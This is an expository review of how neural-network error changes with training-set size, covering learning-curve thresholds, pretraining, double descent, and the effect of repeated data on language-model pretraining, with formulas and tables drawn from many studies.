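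The number of training examples needed depends on the network as well as on the data. On two-level tasks, networks with only two layers learned nothing useful until they had seen a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks did just as badly if their training method kept them from learning new internal features. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations between groups of symbols and the class label, the error of deep networks stayed close to that of random guessing, even when the training set contained more than 90% of all possible inputs. This is good evidence that the correlations make the task learnable.

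A second experiment supports the same mechanism. The researchers swapped groups of symbols for interchangeable ones and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. The swaps stopped affecting activity in the deeper layers at the same training set size at which the error fell.

The formula is less useful for real data. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues guessed that L is 3 and m is between 5 and 15, which gives 1,000 to 30,000 examples. Modern networks need a number in that range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak evidence for the formula. The formula rests on experiments and a heuristic argument, and *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) still describes the m^L scaling as a conjecture.

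A task can also have a series of thresholds. When a network predicts the next symbol in such data instead of the class, it learns the levels one after another. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated in their 2025 paper that each level requires about m² times as much data as the one before. The learning curve is then a staircase whose overall trend is a power law. With m = 8, the steps are a factor of 64 apart in data size, so measurements over a tenfold range could all fall on one flat stretch or all on one drop.

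### Thresholds in a language model

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, looked for such a threshold in natural text. They trained a small version of BERT, a language model that fills in masked words, from scratch on different numbers of sequences from books and Wikipedia. At each dataset size, they trained five models, each to its lowest validation loss. An attention head is a part of the network that determines which other words the network uses when it processes a given word. Over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes, some heads began to link words to the words they grammatically depend on, and the learning curve changed abruptly over the same range.

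They also solved a simplified model in which several heads must find the one informative item in a sequence. In the limit of very large inputs, the heads specialise at an exact ratio of examples to input dimensions. The error is continuous at that ratio but has a kink, whereas the binary perceptron's error jumps. If the informative items contain several patterns of different strength, the heads learn the strongest first and each weaker one at its own later threshold. In one version of the model, the test error rises before the first threshold because the heads fit noise.

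Catteau and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on finite networks cannot establish a true phase transition. They also used only one size of BERT, so it is unclear how the threshold would move in a larger model.

The average curve can hide how abruptly single networks learn. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) trained networks on a parity task, where the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even, and measured the share of runs that learned it at each training set size. Transformers needed more data than convolutional networks, and their success rate rose over a wider range of sizes, partly because the threshold differed from run to run. Even so, a single successful transformer could improve very suddenly during training.

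### How pretraining changes the start of the curve

Most networks trained on small datasets today were pretrained on a large one. Pretraining can eliminate the plateau where a network does no better than guessing. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) trained models on a new shape-matching task. A pretrained model reached 69.5% accuracy after 1,000 training steps and 77.7% after 5,000, while a model trained from scratch stayed at 0%. The comparison varied training time, so it doesn't show how much data the model trained from scratch would have needed.

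Pretraining can also create a flat stretch of its own, at a much lower loss. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) found that the loss of language models falls slowly at first as the fine-tuning set grows, and only later as a power law. The paper fits

C(n) = E + B / (D + n^β)

where D represents what the model already learned about the task in pretraining. The local exponent of the excess loss is β·n^β/(D + n^β), so it starts near zero and reaches half of β when n^β equals D. With β = 0.5 and D = 100, for example, it is 0.05 at 100 examples and 0.25 at 10,000. The more useful the pretraining was, the longer the curve stays flat, and the more a power law fitted to the early points underestimates the later slope.

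Pretraining does not always bend the learning curve. In *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer* (2021), image classifiers pretrained on synthetic pictures and fine-tuned on ImageNet had straight curves on log-log axes from the start. More pretraining lowered the whole curve without changing its slope, and the benefit levelled off. Measurements on the task itself are therefore needed to tell whether pretraining bends a curve or only shifts it.

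The head start can also disappear. The networks that forgot modular addition in Varma and colleagues' experiments had learned it perfectly before training continued on too little data. In the shape-matching study, doubling the fine-tuning from 1,000 to 2,000 steps on 500 sequences cut accuracy from 76.6% to 64.8%. The low-data end of a fine-tuning curve therefore depends on both the amount of data and when training stops.

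### What early points reveal about the later slope

Measurements of a model that does no better than guessing give a lower bound on the data it needs with these settings. They don't show what the exponent will be after the plateau, or whether more data, a larger model or better tuning would end it.

Once the error starts to fall, the slope is informative, but it is too shallow if the transition is gradual, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula or after pretraining, and too steep if the points lie on either side of a sharp drop, as in the BERT experiment. An analyst can compute the local exponent between successive pairs of points to check whether it has settled. A stable value is only weak evidence that it has, because on a staircase-shaped curve the next drop may lie just beyond the largest training set. Formulas made of several power-law pieces can describe such bends once the data include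 them.

Comparing two models on small training sets is safer than forecasting either one's error, provided both are in the power-law region and have the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues recommended such comparisons as a way to choose an architecture without much computation, but left open how to tell whether a training set is large enough to be in that region.

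## Experiments: deep networks that get worse with more data

In linear regression, error peaks where the number of examples equals the number of features. Counting parameters isn't enough to locate the peak for a deep network, because the amount of data the network can fit exactly also depends on the labels and on how long it trains. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) therefore defined the interpolation threshold by how many examples the training procedure can fit almost exactly. They found that some networks do worse when trained on 4.5 times as much data.

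### Effective model complexity

A training procedure T includes the network, the optimiser and the number of training steps. Its effective model complexity (EMC) is the size of the largest training set it can fit almost perfectly:

EMC(T) = the largest n for which T's average training error on n examples is at most ε

The average is over random training sets. Nakkiran and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and admitted they had no principled way to choose it.

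Larger networks and longer training raise the EMC. Wrong labels lower it, since the network has to memorise them one by one. Data augmentation, which trains the network on shifted and mirrored versions of each image, also lowers it. The VC dimension depends on neither the labels nor the training procedure, so it can't explain why the peak moves when either changes.

Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that when the EMC is well below or well above n, any change to the training procedure that raises the EMC will reduce test error. When the two are about equal, they conjectured, such a change may reduce or increase the error. This second claim is compatible with any result, and nobody knows how wide the critical range around the threshold is. An analyst can therefore use the conjecture to identify where test error might rise, but not to predict that it will.

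When test error is plotted against model size, it peaks where the model is just large enough to fit the training set. Adding data lowers most of this curve, but it also moves the peak towards larger models, because fitting more examples takes a larger model. A model that was past the peak can therefore end up on it, as happens in the earlier regression example when the training set grows from 500 to 990 examples.

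Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the peak occurs because a network at the threshold has essentially one way to fit its data, and fitting even a few wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. A larger network has many ways to fit the same data, and training tends to find one that does little damage. Consistent with this, a majority vote among five networks reduced the error most near the threshold, where individual networks are most erratic. The theory supporting this intuition is for linear models, and the mechanism in deep networks is still an open question.

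### Translation with 4,000 and 18,000 samples

The clearest case of more data making a network worse comes from transformers that translate German into English. Nakkiran and colleagues trained six-layer transformers of varying width on subsets of 4,000 and 18,000 samples from IWSLT'14, a dataset of about 160,000 sentences from TED talks. They trained every model for 80,000 steps with no added label noise and no dropout, a form of regularization that randomly switches off parts of the network.

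The larger training set gave a lower test loss at most widths, but a higher one at intermediate widths, because the peak had moved there. Nakkiran and colleagues also fixed two model sizes and varied the number of samples, which gives a learning curve for each size. Both curves had a range in which the loss rose with more data.

Both subsets are small, at roughly 2.5% and 11% of the dataset. The paper reports no repeated runs for this experiment, so it is unclear how much the curves depend on which sentences were in each subset. Because the number of steps was fixed, each sentence in the larger set came up about 4.5 times less often, which may partly explain why the networks could only just fit it.

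### Images with two and four times the data

Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images, with 10% or 20% of the labels randomly replaced by wrong ones. They trained for 500,000 steps of 128 images, or 1,280 passes through the full set of 50,000 images, and measured test error against the correct labels.

For one range of model sizes, doubling the training set did not reduce the error. In a second comparison, averaged over five runs with different subsets and starting weights, even four times as much data did not help networks in a certain size range, although smaller and larger networks improved. The extra data did not hurt in these image experiments, so the abstract's claim that quadrupling the data can hurt is supported only by the translation experiment.

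Such a flat stretch is easy to mistake for the irreducible error, but the training error helps to tell them apart. If the training error is close to zero on the smaller training set and clearly above zero on the larger one, the network has crossed its threshold between those two sizes, and a larger network might still benefit from the extra data.

### Label noise, training length and the choice of error

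Nakkiran and colleagues ran many more experiments that varied model size and kept the data fixed. These show how much the peak depends on label noise. In the table, a ResNet is a deep image network with shortcut connections between layers, CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and Adam and SGD are optimisers.

| Network and data | No added label noise | Added label noise |
|---|---|---|
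| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | plateau | peak, from 5% noise upwards |
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-10 | peak with Adam, none with SGD | peak |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | peak | peak |
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-100 | peak | not reported |
| Transformer, translation | peak | not reported |

Nakkiran and colleagues think that label noise matters only because it makes the data harder for the model to represent. On this view, wrong labels generated by a fixed rule far too complicated for the network to learn would produce the same peak as random ones. The peaks seen with unaltered labels fit this view, although real datasets also contain some labelling mistakes.

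*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found a peak as model size grew in modular arithmetic with noisy labels. The peak appeared with various optimisers, activation functions and noise levels. Networks too small to fit the noise often gave the true answer even for training examples with a wrong label. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger models.

A large network can also cross its threshold during training. Its test error then falls, rises and falls again, even though the data and the network's size stay the same. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this in ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, with all three optimisers and all three learning-rate schedules they tried. In medium-sized networks, which only just fit the data by the end of training, the error fell and rose but did not fall again. A learning curve that peaks after long training may therefore have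 no peak after short training.

Whether error peaks as the training set grows can depend on how error is measured. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) describes a physical learning network of fixed size, trained on different numbers of data points. Its share of wrong answers fell as the training set grew, but its hinge error, which also depends on how far each output is from the correct side, had a peak. The peak came at 6.4 parameters per training point instead of one, which the paper attributes to the network's small size and to restrictions on its parameters, such as not being able to go negative.

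### What ordinary training does to the peak

Most practitioners stop training when the error on held-out data is lowest. When Nakkiran and colleagues did the same, they found no case in which more data hurt. On the translation task with early stopping, 18,000 samples gave a lower loss than 4,000 at every model size. This agrees with their conjecture, because a network never reaches the threshold if training stops before it fits its data.

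However, they knew of no reason to rule out more data hurting performance with early stopping. In one case, ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, test error still peaked as model size increased, even when every run stopped at its best point. Stopping when the error first rises may also miss a better model if the error would have fallen again later.

Regularization does not always prevent double descent. In the paper that OpenAI summarized, convolutional networks trained with weight decay on noisy labels still had a peak, although OpenAI wrote in the summary that double descent occurs "when not using early stopping or regularization". The strength of the penalty matters. In the 2020 paper on optimal regularization, Nakkiran and colleagues removed the peak from convolutional networks by tuning the penalty. They also proved that, in a linear model built on random projections of the inputs,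 larger models do no worse than smaller ones when the best penalty is used.

Slow training can also hide the peak. Liu and Flanigan (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, varied the size of random-feature models trained on handwritten digits. As in linear regression, gradient descent is slowest near the threshold, and there is little or no peak if training ends before the loss gets very low. A low learning rate, one that shrinks quickly, or a large batch size was enough to remove the peak. They obtained similar results with two-layer networks.

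The peak came back with ten times as many training steps. For learning rate and batch size, the new curves exactly matched those from faster settings. But to produce a clear peak, Liu and Flanigan usually had to train 200 to 400 times longer than it took to reach zero training error. They concluded that double descent is unlikely to cause problems in practice. Their experiments did not vary the amount of data, but the same slow convergence should flatten a peak in the learning curve.

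On easy data, the peak may be absent even in networks that fit the training set perfectly. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks of different widths on 10,000 handwritten digits. Test accuracy rose from 89.7% at width 8 to 95.4% at width 32, the smallest width that fit every training image, and levelled off near 97% at larger widths. The paper presents these results under the heading of double descent, but they show no peak in test error.

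### The dispute over practical relevance

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, call double descent an edge case, arguing mainly that normal regularization and early stopping remove it. They suggest this may be why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale generally don't find it. They object to research that explains the peak for its own sake, and make the point with a parody that "explains" double descent by counting the prime numbers among a network's parameters.

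The evidence against double descent from large models is weaker than it looks, because a language model trained on far more text than it can memorise never gets near its threshold, and the conjecture of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts no peak there. Such studies show that the effect is rare where data are plentiful, but they provide little evidence about training for many passes on a small or noisy dataset.

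Noisy data are common in practice. Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021), in *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, report that about 20% of the labels are wrong in JFT-300M, Google's pretraining collection of 300 million images. They therefore advise choosing a model size carefully when data are noisy, but consider early stopping so common and effective that a bad choice is unlikely. They also mention that small models pretrained on more images sometimes did worse after fine-tuning on a different task. This can happen without an interpolation threshold, because the extra data and the test data come from different sources.

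In a blog post also titled *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran and colleagues defended the work on theoretical grounds. Many researchers would like to prove that if a network learns well from n examples, it learns at least as well from n + 1. The translation experiment shows that this cannot be a general theorem for ordinary networks on ordinary data. Loog and colleagues had already constructed counterexamples for simpler learners, but one could dismiss those as contrived. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that double descent has this kind of value, and credit it with prompting researchers to rethink memorisation and overfitting. They object to explanations of it that don't help explain anything else.

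Both sides give much the same advice to someone deciding how much data to collect. With early stopping or a tuned penalty, more data is unlikely to make a deep network worse. The risk is greatest when a fixed training recipe runs for a long time on noisy data and the final training error is just above zero.

### Is parameter count the wrong measure?

Another objection concerns the usual plots of error against the number of parameters. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined well-known examples of double descent in decision trees, boosting and linear regression, and found that the method of adding parameters changes partway along the axis.

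Trees are the clearest case. The original experiment first added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more fully grown trees. Test error falls and may rise again as leaves are added, then only falls as trees are added, so the two curves joined end to end look like double descent. When Curth and colleagues switched from adding leaves to adding trees earlier, the peak moved, so the interpolation threshold did not determine its position.

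They then replaced the raw count with an effective number of parameters, which measures how flexibly a model uses its training labels when it predicts new cases. Plotted against this number, the double descent curves became ordinary U-shapes. Their analysis leaves out deep networks, but Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes a similar argument with a ResNet. Wilson uses the effective dimensionality

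N_eff = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + α)

where λ_i is the curvature of the loss in direction i and α is a constant. A direction in which the loss curves steeply counts as nearly one parameter, and a flat direction as nearly none. As the ResNet became wider, N_eff rose until the network could fit its data and then fell along with the test error. In this sense, the largest networks were simpler than the medium-sized ones. Wilson regards double descent as real but neither new nor peculiar to deep learning.

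An exchange in the comments on the blog post illustrates why raw parameter counts mislead. Nakkiran and colleagues had fitted a polynomial of degree 1,000 to noisy points from a cubic curve, and the result followed the cubic quite closely. A reader then rescaled the polynomial's basis functions so that training no longer favoured the low-degree ones. The new fit was far worse, although it had the same number of parameters.

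This objection is persuasive for plots against model size, but it cannot remove a peak from a learning curve, because a better measure of complexity does not change the number of examples on the horizontal axis. The EMC is also not a parameter count. A better measure can still help explain the peak. Curth and colleagues prove that minimum-norm regression on n examples, when n is smaller than the number of features, is equivalent to ordinary least squares on n directions derived from the inputs. Each new example therefore adds a parameter to fit until n reaches the number of features, after which the number of parameters stays fixed.

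### Autoencoders and language models

The experiments so far mostly concern classifiers and translation, but double descent in data size can also occur in networks trained without labels. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) studied such networks, which compress their inputs and reconstruct them. With the model size fixed, test loss did not fall steadily as the number of training samples grew, and in some cases it had a double-descent peak.

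*Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (Fraij and Dauncey, 2025) compared two kinds of language model on a small collection of Shakespeare's plays. An autoregressive model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it, while a discrete diffusion model learns to fill in randomly masked tokens. Fraij and Dauncey varied the width of the networks and the number of passes through the text, but always trained on the same roughly 302,000 tokens.

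| | Autoregressive | Discrete diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Width at the peak | about 400 | about 600 |
| Peak first visible after | 21 passes | 33 passes |
| Lowest test loss (bits per token) | 6.58 | 7.08 |
| Width and passes at the lowest loss | 432, 18 passes | 1,176, 31 passes |

The diffusion model overfitted only with a larger network and more training. After 50 passes, the diffusion model had the lower loss at widths above 200, but with early stopping the autoregressive model did better at every width. The comparison slightly favours the autoregressive model, because the diffusion loss is an upper bound on the true value.

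Neither model had a pronounced second descent. The loss stayed high beyond the threshold, even with weight decay, so these curves look more like plain overfitting than double descent. Early stopping also removed the rise. Fraij and Dauncey conclude that autoregressive models use small datasets more efficiently, but a comparison at one dataset size doesn't show how either model's loss changes with more text.

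### Diffusion models for images

Image diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, and generate new pictures by starting from pure noise. For *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on 512 to 8,192 small greyscale photographs of faces. They mainly varied the model size, from about 29,000 to 240 million parameters, but also the number of images, n, and the number of noise patterns per image, m. They trained each network for two million steps. Normal training draws fresh noise each time an image is used, so fixing m patterns in advance is a simplification.

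As the networks grew, the test loss fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak moved to larger models when either the number of images or the number of noise patterns per image increased. It lay roughly where the number of parameters equalled the product of these two numbers and the number of pixels per image. For 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels, with eight noise patterns each, that is about 17 million parameters. Normal training uses around 2,000 patterns per image, which would put the peak for the same images at about 4 billion parameters. Urfin and colleagues don't expect this rule to hold in general.

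Unlike in ordinary regression, the second descent ended above the first minimum. This happens because the best way to remove noise from the training images alone is to steer every noisy picture towards one of them. Larger networks get closer to this solution, so they reproduce the training set instead of learning what faces look like in general. Averaging many networks would not help much, because they all make this mistake, which Urfin and colleagues call "malign overfitting".

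They also solved a simplified model with p random features, and the results imply a learning curve for a model of fixed size. The loss is constant while n is below p/m and peaks at n = p/m. It then depends only on the ratio p/n until n reaches p, and only on p after that. With 8,000 features and eight noise patterns per image, the loss would start high, peak at about 1,000 images, fall until about 8,000 and then stay flat. Beyond that point, only a larger model could benefit from more images. The real networks may behave somewhat differently, because the height of their peak changed with n, unlike in the simplified model.

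Regularization removed the peak from the test loss, through the best ridge penalty in the simplified model and early stopping in the real networks. Larger models then did better throughout. But when Urfin and colleagues scored the early-stopped networks by how closely their generated images resembled real ones, a peak remained. They suspect that stopping each run at its best image score, instead of its lowest test loss, would remove that peak too.

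## Experiments: language models trained on repeated data

Until recently, developers trained most large language models on each piece of text only once. This is becoming harder to sustain. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining quadruples each year. Developers can train on the same text several times instead, and even a corpus meant for a single pass contains duplicates that filtering missed. A few repeats often do almost no harm, but under some conditions repetition raises the loss considerably.

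### Unique tokens and total tokens

A model trained for R epochs (passes) on U unique tokens processes D = R·U tokens in total. Compute depends on D, but a learning curve plots loss against U, the size of the training set. A plot of loss against D with U fixed is closer to a training curve.

The usual scaling laws for language models use only model size and D, and researchers fit them to runs in which D equals U. They give the same forecast for 100 billion different tokens as for 1 billion tokens read 100 times. But a repeated token adds no new draw from the source and only lets the model fit an old draw more closely, including its accidental details.

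In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. A scaling law that counted repeated text as new text predicted losses that were too low. The error grew with more epochs, larger models and less unique text.

### Repeating a small part of the data

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiment, 90% of these tokens were unique and the other 10% came from repeating a small subset, so smaller subsets were repeated more times.

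Repeating data a few times or very many times did little damage, but the range in between was surprisingly harmful. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as badly as one half its size trained without repetition. The damage was greatest where the training loss on the repeated subset approached zero, meaning the model could only just memorise it. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising the subset then takes up much of the model's capacity. A language model can apparently reach something like an interpolation threshold on a small part of its data, even if it could never memorise all of it.

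The repetition also broke the power law between loss and model size. With 122 repeats, loss fell along a straight line on log-log axes for models up to about 100 million parameters, but drifted well above that line for larger ones. Measurements from the smaller models alone would not have revealed the coming change.

The average loss can also understate the damage. Training on 3% repeated data at the worst repeat count raised the overall loss no more than shrinking the model by 15% would have. But in some cases it reduced the model's ability to copy a repeated passage to that of a model with a third as many parameters.

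### Repeating the whole corpus

A year later, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reported much milder effects from repeating the whole training set a few times. The study trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. At 8.7 billion parameters, a model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens.

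To describe how repeats lose value, they replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

The constant R* sets how quickly the value declines, and their fit put it at about 15. This gives the following values.

| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of U | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 63% |
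| 44 | 15.1 | 33% |
| unlimited | 16 | 0% |

(A fresh token has a value of 100%.)

Under this formula, the loss can never rise with more epochs, but in the experiments it sometimes did, and the formula greatly underestimated the final loss of models trained for 44 epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues expected suitable regularization to prevent such rises. Kim and colleagues point out that the fit excluded most runs that overfitted, so its good agreement with the remaining runs is only weak evidence that the formula holds under heavy repetition.

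### The most damaging repeat count

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so their small models received far more text per parameter than their large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with token budgets that grow with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on deduplicated educational web pages. The standard budget was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and they also trained the smaller models with budgets from a quarter of that to four times that.

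In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once. The rest came from a separate pool of documents that each appeared R times, shuffled in among the others. If the run has T tokens in total, the pool contains

0.1·T/R

unique tokens. Raising R therefore shrinks the pool without changing the compute or the share of repeated tokens. Chudnovsky and colleagues varied R from 1 up to 20,000 and measured the loss on about 150 million tokens that they had kept out of training.

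For every model size, the loss peaked at an intermediate R. The peak was 1.0 to 4.2% above the loss of the same model trained without repetition, with a median of 3.1%. The loss did not always recover fully at very high R. The peak was a median of only 1.8% above the higher endpoint of each curve.

To express the damage as wasted compute, they fitted a power law with a floor to six runs without repetition:

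L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647×10^5·C^(−0.317)

Here C is compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Inverting the formula gives the compute that a run without repetition would need to reach a given loss. At 344 million parameters, the worst case of repetition reached the same loss as a run without repetition that used 67% of the compute.

| Parameters | Compute wasted at the worst R |
|---|---|
| 34 million | 19% |
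| 48 million | 19% |
| 63 million | 21% |
| 93 million | 21% |
| 153 million | 26% |
| 344 million | 33% |

These percentages are much larger than the rises in loss because the curve is shallow. With an exponent of 0.317, using a third less compute raises the excess over the floor by only about 14%, and the total loss of the largest model by less than 3%. The conversion is also sensitive to the fitted floor, and the formula has three free parameters fitted to only six points. The 33% figure held up when Chudnovsky and colleagues left out one point at a time, but they are more certain that the peak exists than they are of any of the percentages.

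The location of the peak depended mainly on the number of parameters, N, and hardly on the length of training:

R_peak = 2.31×10^10·N^(−0.96)

The 34-million-parameter model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens, and the 344-million-parameter model with about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. A larger model can memorise more, so this fits the idea that repetition does the most damage when the repeated data is about as much as the model can memorise.

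The formula can't hold for very large models, because at about 60 billion parameters it puts the most damaging count at one, which means no repetition. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore take it only as a sign that the capacity to memorise grows faster than compute. Their fit doesn't quite support this, because the most damaging pool grows as C^0.93, which is faster than the number of training tokens but slightly slower than compute.

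Each point on these curves comes from a single run. All runs used the same architecture and corpus, and the repeated data consisted of exact copies with a fixed share of 10%. The weight decay was 0.01, a tenth of the usual setting. Stronger weight decay reduces the harm from repeating a whole corpus, so it may also prevent some of the damage seen here.

### The same peak in linear regression

Chudnovsky and colleagues also found the peak in least squares, so it doesn't require a transformer. In their regression model, the labels depend on many independent features, of which the learner sees only m. The hidden features act like noise. The training set contains n examples that appear once and d examples that appear r times each. The excess test error is proportional to

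tr[(C_u + r·C_d)^(−1) · (C_u + r²·C_d) · (C_u + r·C_d)^(−1)]

where C_u and C_d are the visible feature matrices of the unique and repeated examples, each multiplied by its own transpose, and tr adds up the diagonal.

Copies are harmful because they all carry the same noise, so the variance of the total noise from r copies grows with r². The noise in r independent examples partly cancels, so its variance grows only in proportion to r.

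Suppose the learner sees 100 features and has 9,000 unique examples, plus 1,000 rows for repeated ones. The formula then gives approximately these values.

| Repeats (r) | Different repeated examples (d) | Excess error, as a share of the hidden features' variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0% |

At first, repeating an example more often increases its influence on the weights. With 1,000 copies of one example, the learner fits that example's noise almost completely, but this distorts the weights in only one of 100 directions. In the simulations, learners with more visible features had their peak at a larger pool, as larger language models do. Chudnovsky and colleagues call this an explanatory toy model because it leaves out attention, depth and the training process.

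### When four epochs are too many

How can four epochs be nearly free in one study when repetition is so harmful in another? Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trace much of the difference to a single ratio. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each with a run on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

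0.0203·z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)·N/U

So z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Four epochs with 20 total tokens per parameter give z = 0.6 and an extra loss of only about 0.01. A small subset repeated many times has a very large z, but for such subsets the formula predicts about four times the actual damage. It therefore explains the direction of Hernandez and colleagues' result better than its size.

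In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the loss ended higher than after one epoch on the same text. No formula based on effective data can produce this, because the effective amount never falls below U. Lovelace and colleagues instead keep the fresh-data law and add a penalty, in its simplest version P·(R − 1)·N/U. This fitted both their own runs and those published by Muennighoff and colleagues better than the effective-data formula did.

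They then trained the model that each law predicted would be best. For 500 million unique tokens and the larger of two compute budgets, the effective-data law predicted 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while a more flexible version of the penalty law predicted 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised putting more of any extra compute into epochs than into model size. Lovelace and colleagues attribute this advice to a base law fitted to another group's runs, and report that the disagreement disappears when the base law is refitted.

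The best number of epochs depends on how the amount of unique data grows with model size. Chai and Xiong found that with 1 billion unique tokens, the best number fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, it stayed near 4 on web text at all sizes.

Two studies disagree about how the value of a repeat changes as the number of tokens per parameter grows. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports that the value falls, and concludes that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters with budgets near 20 tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong found that the value rises. Their method is more direct, because they measured the value against actual single-epoch runs. The other study inferred it from a fitted law, where a tiny misfit in loss can produce a large error in value.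 However, Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so the training recipe may also contribute to the disagreement.

The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text and the order of the repetitions. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated mathematics could largely replace unique mathematics, while heavily repeated Wikipedia text was a poor substitute for new articles. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeating each chunk several times in a row, instead of making repeated passes through the whole corpus, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even when all the counts were the same.

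### Stronger regularization

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go when data are fixed and compute is unlimited. They started with 200 million tokens of web text and the usual weight decay of 0.1. Training for too many epochs raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each.

Both problems disappeared when they tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value, and the loss fell steadily as model size increased. Nakkiran and colleagues had seen a well-tuned penalty have the same effect in linear regression.

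In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the repetition penalty P by about 70% but increased the loss of models trained for a single epoch. Strong weight decay therefore helps only when the data is repeated enough.

Weak regularization can also distort comparisons between methods. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared diffusion and autoregressive language models trained on 100 million tokens. With weak regularization, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the autoregressive one, so most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage came from poor regularization of the autoregressive model. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise reports that a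 weight decay of 0.1 does not prevent autoregressive models from overfitting.

Other settings also change the useful number of epochs. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens. Cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 raised the best stopping point from 8 epochs to 20 and lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Regrouping the documents into new sequences at each epoch, together with changes to how the model represents tokens, raised the best stopping point to 32 epochs and lowered the loss to 2.946. A limit of four or eight epochs therefore depends partly on the training recipe. But small batches require many sequential steps. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years of training, though extra chips can shorten training by making each step faster.

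### Averaging several models

An ensemble averages the outputs of several models trained separately on the same data. Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than they estimated a single, infinitely large model would. The members of the best ensembles were trained with less weight decay and for more epochs than would be best for a single model, so each member overfitted more.

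Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain why an ensemble can tolerate this. They analysed random-feature models at the interpolation threshold, with noiseless labels. The error of an ensemble with E members is

shared error + (error of one member − shared error)/E

Late in training, the part of the error that ensemble members share stays bounded, while a single member's error keeps growing. Averaging shrinks the growing part, so the ensemble can usually train for longer. Small language models behaved similarly. On 10 to 100 million unique tokens, a single model's loss reached its minimum after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, and averaging reduced the rise.

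Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight models, and it kept 83% of the improvement. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that training on rephrased text can further lower the loss that ensembles approach as more models are added, whereas training on text generated by a single earlier model of the same kind does not.

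### What this does to the learning curve

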